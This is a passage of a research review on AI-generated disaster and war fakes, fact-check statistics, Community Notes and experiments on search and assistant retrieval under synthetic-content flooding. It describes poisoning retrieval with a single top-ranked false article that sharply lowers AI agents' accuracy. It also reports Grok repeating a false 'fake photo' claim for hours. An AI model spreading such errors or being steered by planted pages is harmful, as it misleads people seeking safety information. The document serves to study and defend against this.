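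Many people would therefore skip the official page even without a summary. But an error does more harm when there is a summary, because more people rely on it alone. The two studies covered everyday searches and counted clicks to websites of every kind. Residents of a town on fire might click more often, or they might be too rushed to click.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated answers on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccine schedules. People trusted the same information less when the researchers presented it as AI-generated. Participants in the Chinese warning experiments similarly trusted AI less than the government. Adding reference links raised trust in the AI answers, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones.

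This suggests that people treat a citation as a sign of quality and seldom check it. The experiment varied the links but not the answers, so it did not test whether people would notice a wrong instruction. If an assistant misreported Marlbeck's evacuation notice, the citation would probably make people trust the answer more, and few would click the link and find the mistake.

Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting that marked the AI's confidence in each part of its answer. The highlighting lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. Showing uncertainty may therefore reduce trust even in the correct parts of an answer, which would give developers a commercial reason to hide uncertainty.

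### Danger, time pressure and distrust

Participants in these experiments were in no danger when they judged search results, news articles or AI answers on a screen, and wrong answers had no consequences for them. Fear might make people check more sources, which can delay their escape, or it might make them follow the first instruction they see. Time pressure could also make a search result's rank matter more. Williams-Ceci and colleagues made participants scroll through all ten results, which someone packing a car to evacuate is unlikely to do.

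People who distrust official sources were probably underrepresented as well. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment, 85% of participants supported vaccination, and participants in the hot bath study were unusually well educated and leaned Democratic. We can learn little from these samples about people like the Maui survivors who believed the rumor about FEMA. The vaccine advertisements reached a much broader public, but few people rated the advertisers as trustworthy to begin with, and the advertisements didn't noticeably change that.

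The experiments also measured clicks, ratings and survey answers, not whether anyone left home or stayed indoors. Agencies could measure behavior more directly by running trials during evacuation drills. For example, they could randomly send some households a short alert and others the same alert with a link to a map, then record who reaches the right shelter. People in a drill wouldn't feel the fear of a real emergency, but the trial would test whether they can follow the instructions.

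## How much synthetic content has appeared in recent emergencies

In those experiments, researchers decided how many false results each person saw. In a real emergency, the mix of true and false content depends on what people post, and the available figures are only rough measures of it. Fact-checkers' counts are the most reliable because someone has examined each item. View totals are much larger but less informative, since they include people who scrolled past in a second or were thousands of miles from the danger. Claims that a crisis set a record are weaker still unless someone counted earlier crises the same way.

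### From a small share to about a fifth

In 2023 and 2024, researchers who looked for AI fakes in emergencies found fairly few. According to Brookings, AI content was a small fraction of the misleading material in the first days of the war between Israel and Hamas, and it did not derail the 2024 elections. *Part of the problem and part of the solution*, from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body that coordinates a network of fact-checking organizations, found that 1.3% of fact-checks mentioned AI. People could already find plenty of fake war footage without AI. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* describes three clips from the video game Arma 3 that people shared at the start of every new conflict for a decade.

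The share had grown by June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war. The Israeli Internet Association analyzed 592 fact-checks of that war by 50 organizations, The Jerusalem Post reported. About a fifth of the false items were AI-made, while more than 70% were real material with the wrong time, place or framing. EDMO's monthly counts, which cover false stories on every subject, then rose until the following spring:

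| Month | Fact-checks published | About content made or altered with AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

The first three rows come from EDMO's *Monthly brief no. 53* (2025), *Monthly brief no. 55* (2026) and *Monthly brief no. 58* (2026), and the last from EDMO (2026). Hurricane Melissa struck in October. March was the first full month of the Iran war, and 39% of that month's fact-checks were about the war.

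The war accounts for only part of the increase. The March share only matched the record set in January, before the fighting began. EDMO thinks AI-made videos of fans at the men's soccer World Cup probably caused the rise in June. AI material seems to have become a regular part of viral content, with emergencies adding more for a few weeks.

Fact-checkers also choose what to check. They probably favor items that have spread widely and that they can settle quickly, such as a video with a generator's watermark. AI's share of fact-checks is therefore not its share of what people saw. A second count gives a similar result, but it isn't independent, because it comes from the news agency AFP, which also contributes to EDMO's figures. AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the Iran war by April 1, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI, according to Chopra's *What's real anymore?*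 (2026).

A third count is useful only for showing when AI cases appeared. The Brazilian agency Lupa studied 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages, and 81.2% of the cases involving AI dated from January 2024 to March 2026, according to Agência Brasil (2026).

About four in five of the false items that fact-checkers examined at the height of the war did not involve AI, according to the best available evidence.

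### Community Notes and what they count

X's Community Notes offer a different measure. Any enrolled user can write a note that adds context to a post, and other enrolled users rate whether it helps. X publishes a note under the post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system, which *Community Notes by X* explains in detail, predicts each rating with a simple model:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

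Here μ is the average of all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a spectrum of viewpoints, which the system infers from past ratings. The note's own score, iₙ, is high when people rate the note as helpful more often than the rest of the model would predict. X shows the note once iₙ passes a fixed threshold.

Suppose a note identifies a video of a burning city as AI-generated, and sixty people who nearly always agree with one another rate it helpful. The model attributes most of their approval to their shared viewpoint, so the note stays hidden. If thirty of them and thirty of their usual opponents rate it helpful instead, a shared viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so iₙ rises and the note appears.

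This design prevents one side from voting its own notes into view, but it is slow. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that only about 10% of notes reached helpful status and that the share was falling. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD, 2025), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. Most people who see a post see it in the first hours. The threshold also stays the same in an emergency, and a company can't reassign volunteers to a crisis as it could its own staff.

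Brookings searched X's public data on Community Notes, including hidden notes, for terms related to AI. It found more than 5,000 matching notes since the start of the Iran war, the highest level since generative AI tools became widely available. These notes had made up about 7 to 8% of all notes for two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. Their number had already surged after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and after violence in Minnesota related to US immigration enforcement. The share of notes rated helpful fell over the longer period.

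A note that mentions AI is not proof that anyone used it. The search terms included "bot," "palm" and "gemini," so a note accusing the poster of being a bot would count, and one about a palm tree might. A note arguing that a clip is genuine and not AI would count too. Note writers may be wrong, and one post can have several notes. People who have heard a lot about AI fakes will also suspect them more often.

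The increase is more informative than the level, because Brookings used the same search for both periods. A fivefold rise is too large for irrelevant search results to explain, though greater suspicion of synthetic content could account for some of it. The fall in helpful ratings, which covers notes on every subject, is harder to interpret. Brookings points to the limited number of volunteers, but a growing number of poor notes would have the same effect.

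### Fakes of the 2026 Iran war

Journalists who tracked the war found individual fakes that spread widely. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found one AI video of missiles striking Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts. Another, of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire, drew tens of millions of views. A third, of the tower collapsing, had 10 million views after 20 hours without a Community Note and more than 12 million when a note appeared a few hours later.

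AI also produced fake satellite images. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a picture supposedly showing extensive damage to a US Navy base in Bahrain. Iran had struck the base, and BBC Verify had confirmed real videos of the attack. But the picture was an altered satellite image from February 2025. Three vehicles were parked in exactly the same places in both images, and Google's watermark detector showed that someone had made or edited the picture with Google's AI. Fakes like this are awkward to correct because they exaggerate a real event.

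Governments also published synthetic material under their own names. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, which he does not speak. The footage was real but the voice was AI-generated, according to *AI on the frontlines* from Eurovision News Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification network. The message was presumably what Netanyahu meant to say. Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI-made picture of a child's bloodied schoolbag to illustrate a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab that had killed more than a hundred children. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that only a handful of the false claims it tracked originated with Iranian state media.

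The best counts of fakes from the 2026 Iran war are small compared with the view totals. *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson, 2026) reported that The New York Times had identified more than 110 separate AI images and videos in two weeks. NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) had listed 169 false claims by November 13, not all of them involving AI. The largest view figure comes from ISD, which found that a network of X accounts posting AI content about the war had passed a billion views. That total doesn't show how many people the views came from or where those people were.

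Claims that the war set a record are based on impressions, because nobody had a comparable count for earlier wars. On the war's fifth day, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, who follows synthetic content closely, wrote that it "might have already broken the record" for viral AI images and videos in a conflict.

These reports don't show that fakes hid official advice. Dubai would have been a good place to check, since residents faced real strikes and needed to know where to shelter, but nobody recorded whether those who searched for shelter advice found it. Missiles had hit a terminal at Dubai's airport but not the Burj Khalifa, and genuine videos of smoke near the tower circulated alongside the fakes. Many influencers in the city, which has strict rules about what people may publish, posted near-identical messages that Dubai was safe. Those rules may have reduced the number of honest eyewitness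 accounts as much as AI increased the number of false ones.

### What X pays for a fake

Some of the fakes come from people who want the money X pays for views. To qualify, an account must subscribe to X's premium service and reach five million impressions in three months. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, called viral AI content "a money printer" for accounts in the scheme. X does not publish its payment rates, but Graham estimated them at $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users.

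Graham's figures imply that a single fake earns very little. If all 12 million views of the video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing had come from verified users, it would have earned $96 to $144, and the real sum would be lower. A billion views would bring in at most $12,000. Posting fakes makes financial sense only for someone who can produce clips almost for free and post many of them, which generative AI allows, and it makes more sense in places where $100 is a good week's pay.

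In early March 2026, X announced that creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated would lose their revenue share for 90 days, and permanently after a second offense. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to game the payments, but gave no supporting data.

The rule has several gaps. Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?* (2026) reported that X said it would identify violations through Community Notes or metadata that AI tools leave in a file. Anyone can strip the metadata, and most notes never become visible. The rule covers only videos of armed conflict, so it wouldn't apply to a fake satellite image or a fake video of a hurricane. Losing revenue also doesn't deter anyone who posts for political reasons.

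Two weeks into the war, the effect of X's crackdown was hard to see. Joe Bodnar, a researcher at ISD, said the feeds he monitors were still full of AI war content. One premium account's AI clip of an Iranian strike on Israel got more views than Bier's announcement of the crackdown. Another premium account ignored Bier's personal request to label a Burj Khalifa video, which stayed up and passed two million views. X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had penalized, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether X enforced the rule weakly or the rule had little influence on what people posted.

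### Real footage dismissed as fake

Widespread fakes also make genuine material easier to dismiss, an effect known as the liar's dividend. In March 2026, a trick of the light made Netanyahu appear to have six fingers in a real video of a press conference. Posts on X, one of which drew nearly five million views, suggested that he was dead and that Israel was hiding it with an AI double. Netanyahu then released a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands. Skeptics asked why the cup stayed full after a large sip, and cited a detection tool that rated the clip 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Other tools gave the opposite result. EDMO listed the story among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month.

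A more serious case followed the school strike in Minab, when opposition media and accounts run by Iranians abroad dismissed verified photographs of casualties as AI-generated or recycled, sometimes only because the lighting looked too good, according to Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS in Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). Others falsely accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE of publishing a fake picture of the destruction, and Grok, X's chatbot, repeated the error for hours. The embassy's invented schoolbag must have made the real photographs easier to dismiss.

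*The First AI War*, by the Persian-language fact-checking organization Factnameh, describes authentic photographs of Tehran that people were already labeling as fake during the fighting in June 2025. Marchl and colleagues found that such claims had become more common as the 2026 war went on. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, considers the loss of trust in real news a bigger problem than belief in false news. That may be right, but the evidence consists of striking cases, and nobody has measured how many people rejected genuine footage because of such claims.

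In a local disaster, this kind of doubt could slow people's response. If a Marlbeck resident posts a real video of smoke drifting over the river bridge, neighbors may dismiss it as AI-generated and drive toward the smoke. A detection tool wouldn't settle whether the video is real, since such tools disagreed about Netanyahu. A fire crew's photograph, posted on the department's page with the time and street, would help more.

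### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, as a Category 5 storm, about four weeks after OpenAI released its text-to-video model Sora 2. AFP found dozens of fakes before the storm arrived, most with Sora's watermark. Some showed floods, sharks and invented newscasts, but the more dangerous ones showed Jamaicans partying, boating and jet-skiing as if the storm were harmless.

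Labels on AI videos did not help much. Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* traced one clip to a TikTok account whose caption described it as a simulation, but other accounts left out that warning when they reposted it. Another clip showed a man being swept away by floodwater, and commenters asked whether anyone had helped him even though the clip still had its Sora logo and an AI hashtag.

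News reports said that AI-generated fakes about Hurricane Melissa crowded out safety information. The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* said they diverted attention from it, and The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* made the claim in its headline. Neither measured where official updates appeared or how many people saw them. The Weather Network also reported that TikTok had removed at least two dozen of the fake videos.

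The closest thing to evidence that synthetic content displaced authoritative information comes from Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*. For part of the day the storm made landfall, the top TikTok result for Melissa was a misleading compilation with more than 1.3 million views. But the video consisted mostly of old clips of other storms, so it could have existed without generative AI. Nobody recorded how long it stayed on top, which official posts ranked below it, or whether people in Jamaica got the same result as European journalists.

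There is some sign that the fakes reached Jamaicans. PBS News' *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (2025) reports that a government minister complained of seeing them in many WhatsApp groups and urged people to use official channels. But power cuts kept some residents offline, and AAP's *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online* found accounts in Australia and New Zealand sharing the fakes. Viewers in those countries were in no danger from believing them.

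### Storm alerts, earthquakes and floods in 2026

Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) describes AI-made weather alerts that appeared on Facebook in September 2026, each targeting one US state. They followed a template in which only the place names changed: a colorful radar map, the names of the main cities, a list of dangers such as flash floods and downed trees, and sensible advice to charge devices and avoid flooded roads. One showed what looked like a hurricane over Indiana, and another warned Florida of a storm when forecasters expected no hurricane.

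None of the alerts gave a date, so they looked urgent whenever someone came across them. They competed more directly with official warnings than the fake sharks from Hurricane Melissa did, because they used the same format and gave the same kind of information. They also used hashtags that a worried person might search, such as #IndianaWeather. Lead Stories described such posts as viral but gave no view counts, and did not check whether they appeared above the National Weather Service's posts. Even if the fake alerts ranked lower, they could make people slower to respond to real warnings, as false siren alarms can.

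The best evidence that false information changed behavior comes from Venezuela's double earthquake on June 24, 2026, though AI does not seem to have been the main cause. A false tsunami alert sent residents of the coastal state of La Guaira fleeing until local fact-checkers and the authorities debunked it. In *Denying is not fact-checking* (2026), the fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News called the aftermath the largest episode of its kind it had documented. The group attributed most of the rumors to ordinary citizens acting spontaneously and did not mention AI.

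Much of the false footage of the Venezuela earthquakes was old. According to Fact Crescendo's *Multiple Viral Videos Falsely Linked to the Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026), one widely shared clip of two towers collapsing had already circulated after several earlier earthquakes. It can also be uncertain whether a fake was made with AI. In *FAKE Video Shows Two Towers Crashing Into Each Other During Venezuela Earthquakes*, Payne (2026) reports that a detection tool rated the video 98.6% likely to be AI-generated, but that it may equally have been a conventional 3D simulation. A count of AI fakes would probably include it in either case.

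Official information was scarce in Venezuela, and the volume of fakes had little to do with it. The government had blocked dozens of independent news sites and had restricted access to X since August 2024. An official account stamped stories it disliked as "fake," often with no proof beyond the word of the institution being criticized. Vague government announcements about aid also made phishing easier for fraudsters. Ranking official sources higher would have been of limited use to people with good reason to doubt them.

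People in China used AI tools to fabricate reports of floods and other disasters, and the authorities responded with administrative and criminal penalties, according to the OECD incident database entry *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China*. The entry's summary, which an AI system wrote, reports public panic and disrupted emergency work but gives no figures. The penalties show that officials took the rumors seriously, but not that the rumors displaced official warnings.

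### What people in the danger zone saw

Nearly all these figures describe what people posted, or how often people anywhere in the world watched it. An emergency manager would want to know what share of the people who needed to act saw the official instruction, and whether something false reached them first. These figures give little information about either, and the same is true of the view counts for the Los Angeles wildfires.

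Researchers could close part of this gap with methods they already use. Forecasters warned of Melissa several days ahead, which was enough time to set up browsers and phones in Kingston and search for the storm every hour on Google, TikTok and YouTube. The saved pages would have shown how often official advice appeared on the first screen, and whether AI material, old clips or ordinary news took its place. To study private groups such as the minister's WhatsApp chats, researchers would need volunteers willing to share what they received.

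Platforms could answer more quickly because they know roughly where their viewers are. For each major emergency, they could publish how many people inside the official warning area saw a post from the responsible agency, when they first saw it, and how many saw posts that fact-checkers later found false. A local emergency like Marlbeck's would still need separate work, because researchers get no notice and there may be too few posts for a reliable count.

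## Laboratory tests of search when synthetic pages fill the pool

Laboratory tests can show how synthetic pages push out real ones, which the counts from real emergencies could not. Researchers choose how many synthetic pages to add and see what happens to the rest. To get that control, most tests leave out much of what a commercial search engine uses, such as links and site reputation.

### Twenty synthetic pages against ten real ones

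*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries with human-checked answers, and fetched ten top Google results for each. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, write twenty synthetic pages per question, and added these to the pool one at a time until two-thirds of its pages were synthetic. A ranker chose the best ten pages, and a language model wrote an answer from them.

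The researchers compared two rankers. One was BM25, a long-established formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, giving extra weight to rare ones. The other was GPT-5-nano itself, which read the pages and ordered them by relevance.

They also tried two kinds of synthetic page. For the rewritten pages, the model merged a random selection of the ten real pages into a new article and worked in rare keywords taken from them, as a content farm might. For the false pages, it wrote a clickbait draft without seeing the real pages, then swapped names and numbers for plausible wrong ones. The table gives the synthetic share of the top ten:

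| Synthetic share of the pool | Rewritten pages, BM25 | Rewritten pages, model ranker | False pages, BM25 | False pages, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 14.0% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 24.3% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 0.09% |

Rewritten pages made up a larger share of the search results than of the pool under both rankers. But the accuracy of the answers barely changed. Under BM25, 68.2% were correct before the flood of synthetic pages and 67.7% at the end. A stronger model judged 67% of the rewritten pages correct, compared with 52% of the real ones. Monitoring only the accuracy of answers would not have revealed that synthetic pages supplied 87% of the citations.

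That stability probably depends on the questions, which were everyday ones with settled answers. In Marlbeck, the fire department may issue a notice at 3:10 telling people north of the canal to leave, then extend the order to the whole town at 4:00. There could then be twenty rewrites of the first notice, all of them wrong.

The false pages did much worse, especially with the model ranker, which rejected nearly all of them. This does not show that the ranker could tell true from false, because the judge found the right answer in 38% of the "false" pages, not far below the 52% for real pages. The ranker may have rejected them for their clickbait style, or because they did not address the question well. Yu and colleagues did not run the harder test of a false evacuation notice in plain official prose.

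### What an average real page loses

Suppose the fire department's notice is one of ten real pages about the fire, and content farms add twenty rewrites. With a top ten that is 81% synthetic, the real pages share what is left:

10 × (1 − 0.81) = 1.9 places

1.9 places ÷ 10 real pages = 19%

An average real page therefore keeps its place in the results about 19% of the time. Before the synthetic pages were added, all ten real pages appeared because there was nothing else to show.

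Most of that loss comes from the number of synthetic pages. A ranker that picked ten of the thirty pages at random would show each one 33% of the time. BM25 tended to rank the rewrites above the real pages, which lowered the figure to 19% for each real page and raised it to about 40% for each synthetic one. Removing that bias would help, but if the farms added ninety rewrites instead of twenty, even a random choice would show each real page only 10% of the time.

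An official page may rank better than average because its site has a history. Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, so a notice on an established county website starts with some advantage over a page on a week-old content farm. Yu and colleagues' rankers scored the text without any information about the site's history.

The official page is also often late. When it appears, rewrites of news reports may already hold the top places, and the search engine may not have crawled it yet. Its wording can hurt its ranking too, because a notice about a "hazardous materials incident" matches a search for "toxic smoke" less well than an article written for that search.

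### Whether rankers prefer AI text

In 2024, before the flooding experiments, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers, which compare the meaning of a query and a page instead of their words, ranked AI-written passages above human ones that said the same thing. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result and also tested such retrievers before their final training. At that stage, one retriever, Contriever, scored +19.9 on a set of scientific claims, where positive scores mean a preference for human writing. After training on MS MARCO, it scored −25.5.

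*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in tests of 13 retrievers on 14 sets of documents. The five retrievers trained on examples of relevant passages favored AI text on almost every set, including a collection of COVID-19 research. General-purpose and untrained retrievers had mixed preferences.

Retrievers probably favor AI text because the passages people marked as relevant in the training data were more fluent and specific than the rest, and AI text tends to be fluent and specific too. Researchers still dispute how much fluency matters. Xion and Nejdl found that their measure of it agreed with relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues found only weak correlations between fluency and ranking, but they reduced the bias both by choosing better training examples and by adjusting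 trained retrievers. A search company can therefore remove much of this preference, but thirty pages would still be competing for ten places.

### Answers built on earlier answers

An AI assistant can retrieve its own writing as a source when someone publishes one of its answers as an article. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 1,019 questions. In each round, the model answered each question ten times, and the researchers turned one or more of the answers into articles and added them to the model's sources.

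The researchers called a question "collapsed" when its ten answers became essentially the same. For comparison questions, such as the best restaurants in a city, this meant that all ten answers named the same items. That happened in 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%). In one version, the researchers replaced a single source per round, and the share of comparison questions that had collapsed rose from about 3% at the start to 23% after the first replacement.

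In that version of the test, the models cited 38.9% of the articles they had written themselves, 9.4% of other AI-written sources and 7.4% of human-written ones. A model that scored the articles rated the self-written ones as more direct and better organized. Among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the models still cited 38.2% of their own articles and 13.3% of the others.

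Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, a marketing company whose clients have an interest in how assistants choose sources. Their design is open enough to check, and no collapse occurred in a control that kept self-written articles out of the pool. The more important limit for emergencies is that they left out factual questions, for which ten identical answers would be desirable.

Agreement between models is harmful only if they agree on something wrong. An assistant that told the first Marlbeck resident the smoke was chlorine, based on two bad articles, could retrieve its own guess, repeated on a third website, by half past two. The experiment suggests it might give that page extra weight, but nobody has tested this with a fact that is still unknown.

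### One false page in first place

Yu and colleagues' answering model almost never cited the false pages, possibly because it already knew many of the answers. In an emergency, a model can't know the answers in advance. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, removed that advantage by generating four fictional worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Only some of the sites were reliable, but several independent articles supported each true claim. They also dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts.

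Six OpenAI models then answered 587 questions and could run up to 100 rounds of searches. In half the trials, the researchers put one detailed false article at the top of the first set of results.

| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The two smallest models failed almost completely in both conditions. The others could have caught the false claim, since it usually appeared in one article and the true one in several, but they did little extra searching to check it. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, but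 the group was small and worked in only one of the worlds.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers gave them a plain prompt with no advice on checking sources. Newer models with better instructions may do much better. But this test is closer to the first hour of an emergency than Yu and colleagues' is, because the facts are new and the model can't rely on what it already knows. It also suggests that a single bad article, rather than the two in Marlbeck or a flood of them, is enough if it ranks first.

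Models take account of who makes a claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on invented facts about which sources such as governments, newspapers and social media users disagreed, and found that the models followed a highly consistent order of credibility. But repeating a claim from low-credibility sources could reverse a model's choice, and a flood of synthetic pages provides that repetition. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that many mostly machine-written sites share an owner, so a model that counts websites will also overestimate how many people have confirmed a claim.

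### What it costs to fake each signal

A ranking signal survives flooding only if faking it stays expensive. Writing used to be a real cost for anyone who wanted to fill a results page, and generative AI has almost removed it. What remains is the cost of acquiring whatever the search engine rewards. A simple way to put it is:

cost per page = w + s ÷ n

Here w is the cost of writing one page, s is the cost of obtaining the signal, such as a trusted web address, and n is the number of pages that can use the signal before the engine reacts. Suppose an old domain with a good reputation costs $3,000. It adds 30 cents to the cost of each page if it carries 10,000 pages, but $150 if the engine drops the site after 20.

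The signal must also be one that honest sources have when they need it, because a test that filters out content farms is of little use to Marlbeck if it also filters out the fire department.

Matching the words in a search takes almost no effort. In Yu and colleagues' test, a cheap model took the keywords from the real pages, and the copies outranked the originals. The fire department could improve its ranking by using the words residents search for, but everyone else could do the same.

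Freshness is also an unreliable ranking signal. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tested seven language models as rankers by adding invented publication dates to passages without otherwise changing the text. All seven moved newer-looking passages up. The average date of passages in the upper half of the list moved forward by about four to fifteen months, depending on the model and test collection. A search engine can defeat false dates by using the time its crawler first found a page instead of the printed date, but this doesn't help against a content farm that publishes a new page every minute.

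Links are harder to fake, because a link from a widely linked site counts for more than one from a site nobody links to. A thousand generated pages that link to one another therefore pass on little importance. Buying links works better, but Google prohibits it. There is some indirect evidence that heavily linked sites still contain less AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages archived between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked.

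A page with a large share of AI text isn't necessarily spam, and the well-linked sites may simply have more old pages. The bigger problem for emergencies is that legitimate sites can also have few links. The two least linked groups contain 99% of all domains, and Visokay and colleagues' examples include a German hair salon, a Florida lodge and a Zurich city council. Marlbeck's fire department would be in these groups too, alongside the content farms, so links would hardly protect it, though they protect the National Weather Service quite well.

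Building a site's reputation honestly takes years, but Google's policies describe people taking shortcuts by buying expired domains, including ones that government agencies used to own, breaking into sites to add pages, and renting space on respected sites. The new pages then benefit from trust that somebody else earned. The presumption that helps a late official notice on an established site would also help a false notice that an intruder plants there. Google can penalize pages that exploit a host's reputation, but not when they appear to users in the European Economic Area, where it may instead rank that part of the site separately.

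Reputation is probably still the best ordinary signal, provided search engines catch misuse quickly enough to keep n small. A town whose site has little reputation could legitimately benefit from that of an established county or state website by posting its notices there.

Engagement, such as clicks and shares, is a weaker signal. Automated accounts can generate some of it, and real people click on and share dramatic falsehoods. None of these experiments included engagement, so how well it resists flooding is a matter of judgment. It also can't help much in the first minutes, when a new official page has had no visitors.

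A fixed list of trusted sites holds up best against synthetic pages. Search companies already favor established sources in their crisis boxes and news shelves, and a list goes further by naming the sites in advance. If a results page reserves one place for the responsible agency, synthetic pages can't displace it, however many compete for the other nine. An attacker would have to get onto the list or break into a listed site. The list could start from the WMO's register of alerting authorities and FEMA's list of agencies approved to send phone alerts.

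Web addresses offer a rougher version of the same idea. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 5.8% of .gov pages and 29.5% of .com pages. Most of the gap remained after they adjusted for differences in language, length and links.

Someone also has to keep the list current, or Marlbeck's fire department could be missing from it. An agency in the reserved place may be silent, mistaken or, in a war, dishonest, so the engine still needs to show independent sources nearby. The list needs a rule for which agency covers each place and hazard, or a health ministry's page could appear where a flood warning should.

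### Rules against mass-produced pages

Search engines can also deter flooding by removing the pages. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", meaning the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. It replaced an older rule about automatically generated content. The new rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages, so Google does not need to prove that a machine wrote them. Google allows publishers to use generative AI, but warns that using it to produce many pages without adding value may break the rule.

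*Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google enforces its policy. Google publishes no page-count threshold for violations. An automated system called SpamBrain can lower a site's ranking without notice, and human reviewers can impose a penalty that the owner may appeal. Pages that break the rule also cannot carry Google's ads, which may matter as much as ranking to a site that depends on advertising. Gizmodo reported that Google's spam rules now also cover attempts to manipulate its AI-written answers.

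Most of the evidence that Google acts on the policy comes from the search marketing trade. *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reported a worldwide update on August 18, and *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reported another on September 24. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) collected accounts that the August update had hit mass-generated AI pages. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*, by the consultant Gabe (2026), presented four case studies, including some of scaled and AI-generated content. These reports show that some sites lost their rankings, but not how many offenders kept their rankings or how many harmless sites lost theirs. Schwartz warned that any such update may cause collateral damage.

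In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing and tested fifteen pages from each site that had enough text. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top twenty. The method mistook 0.12% of human-written sites for machine-written ones and tends to miss text from the newest models, so the true share of machine-written sites is probably higher. An earlier related study, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), found no significant evidence that these sites ranked lower than others on Bing.

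These counts suggest that Bing's ranking alone wasn't filtering out mostly machine-written sites, at least for how-to questions. They don't prove that Bing neglected its own rules, because such sites may be useful. No equally careful count exists for Google or for searches during an emergency.

The other problem is that updates can come too late to help in an emergency. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, treated the 37 days between the August and September updates as a sign that Google's cycle had sped up. SpamBrain keeps working between updates, so it could stop a network that had already published fake guides to fires in two hundred other towns, but it has much less evidence about a site created that afternoon.

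Whether the policy applies also depends on purpose and scale. It would cover one operator who spread forty guides to chemical smoke across forty websites to hide what they were doing, but not forty separate businesses that each published one reasonable guide.

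## Audits of the sources AI assistants cite

AI assistants usually list their sources, so researchers can check which pages they pick from the live web. These audits resemble search audits but can also test whether a cited page supports the answer and how much of the answer reflects that page. Companies replace their models often, so a version tested in 2025 may no longer be in use. The kinds of failure these audits find are therefore a better guide to current assistants than the exact rates.

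### Cited pages that AI wrote

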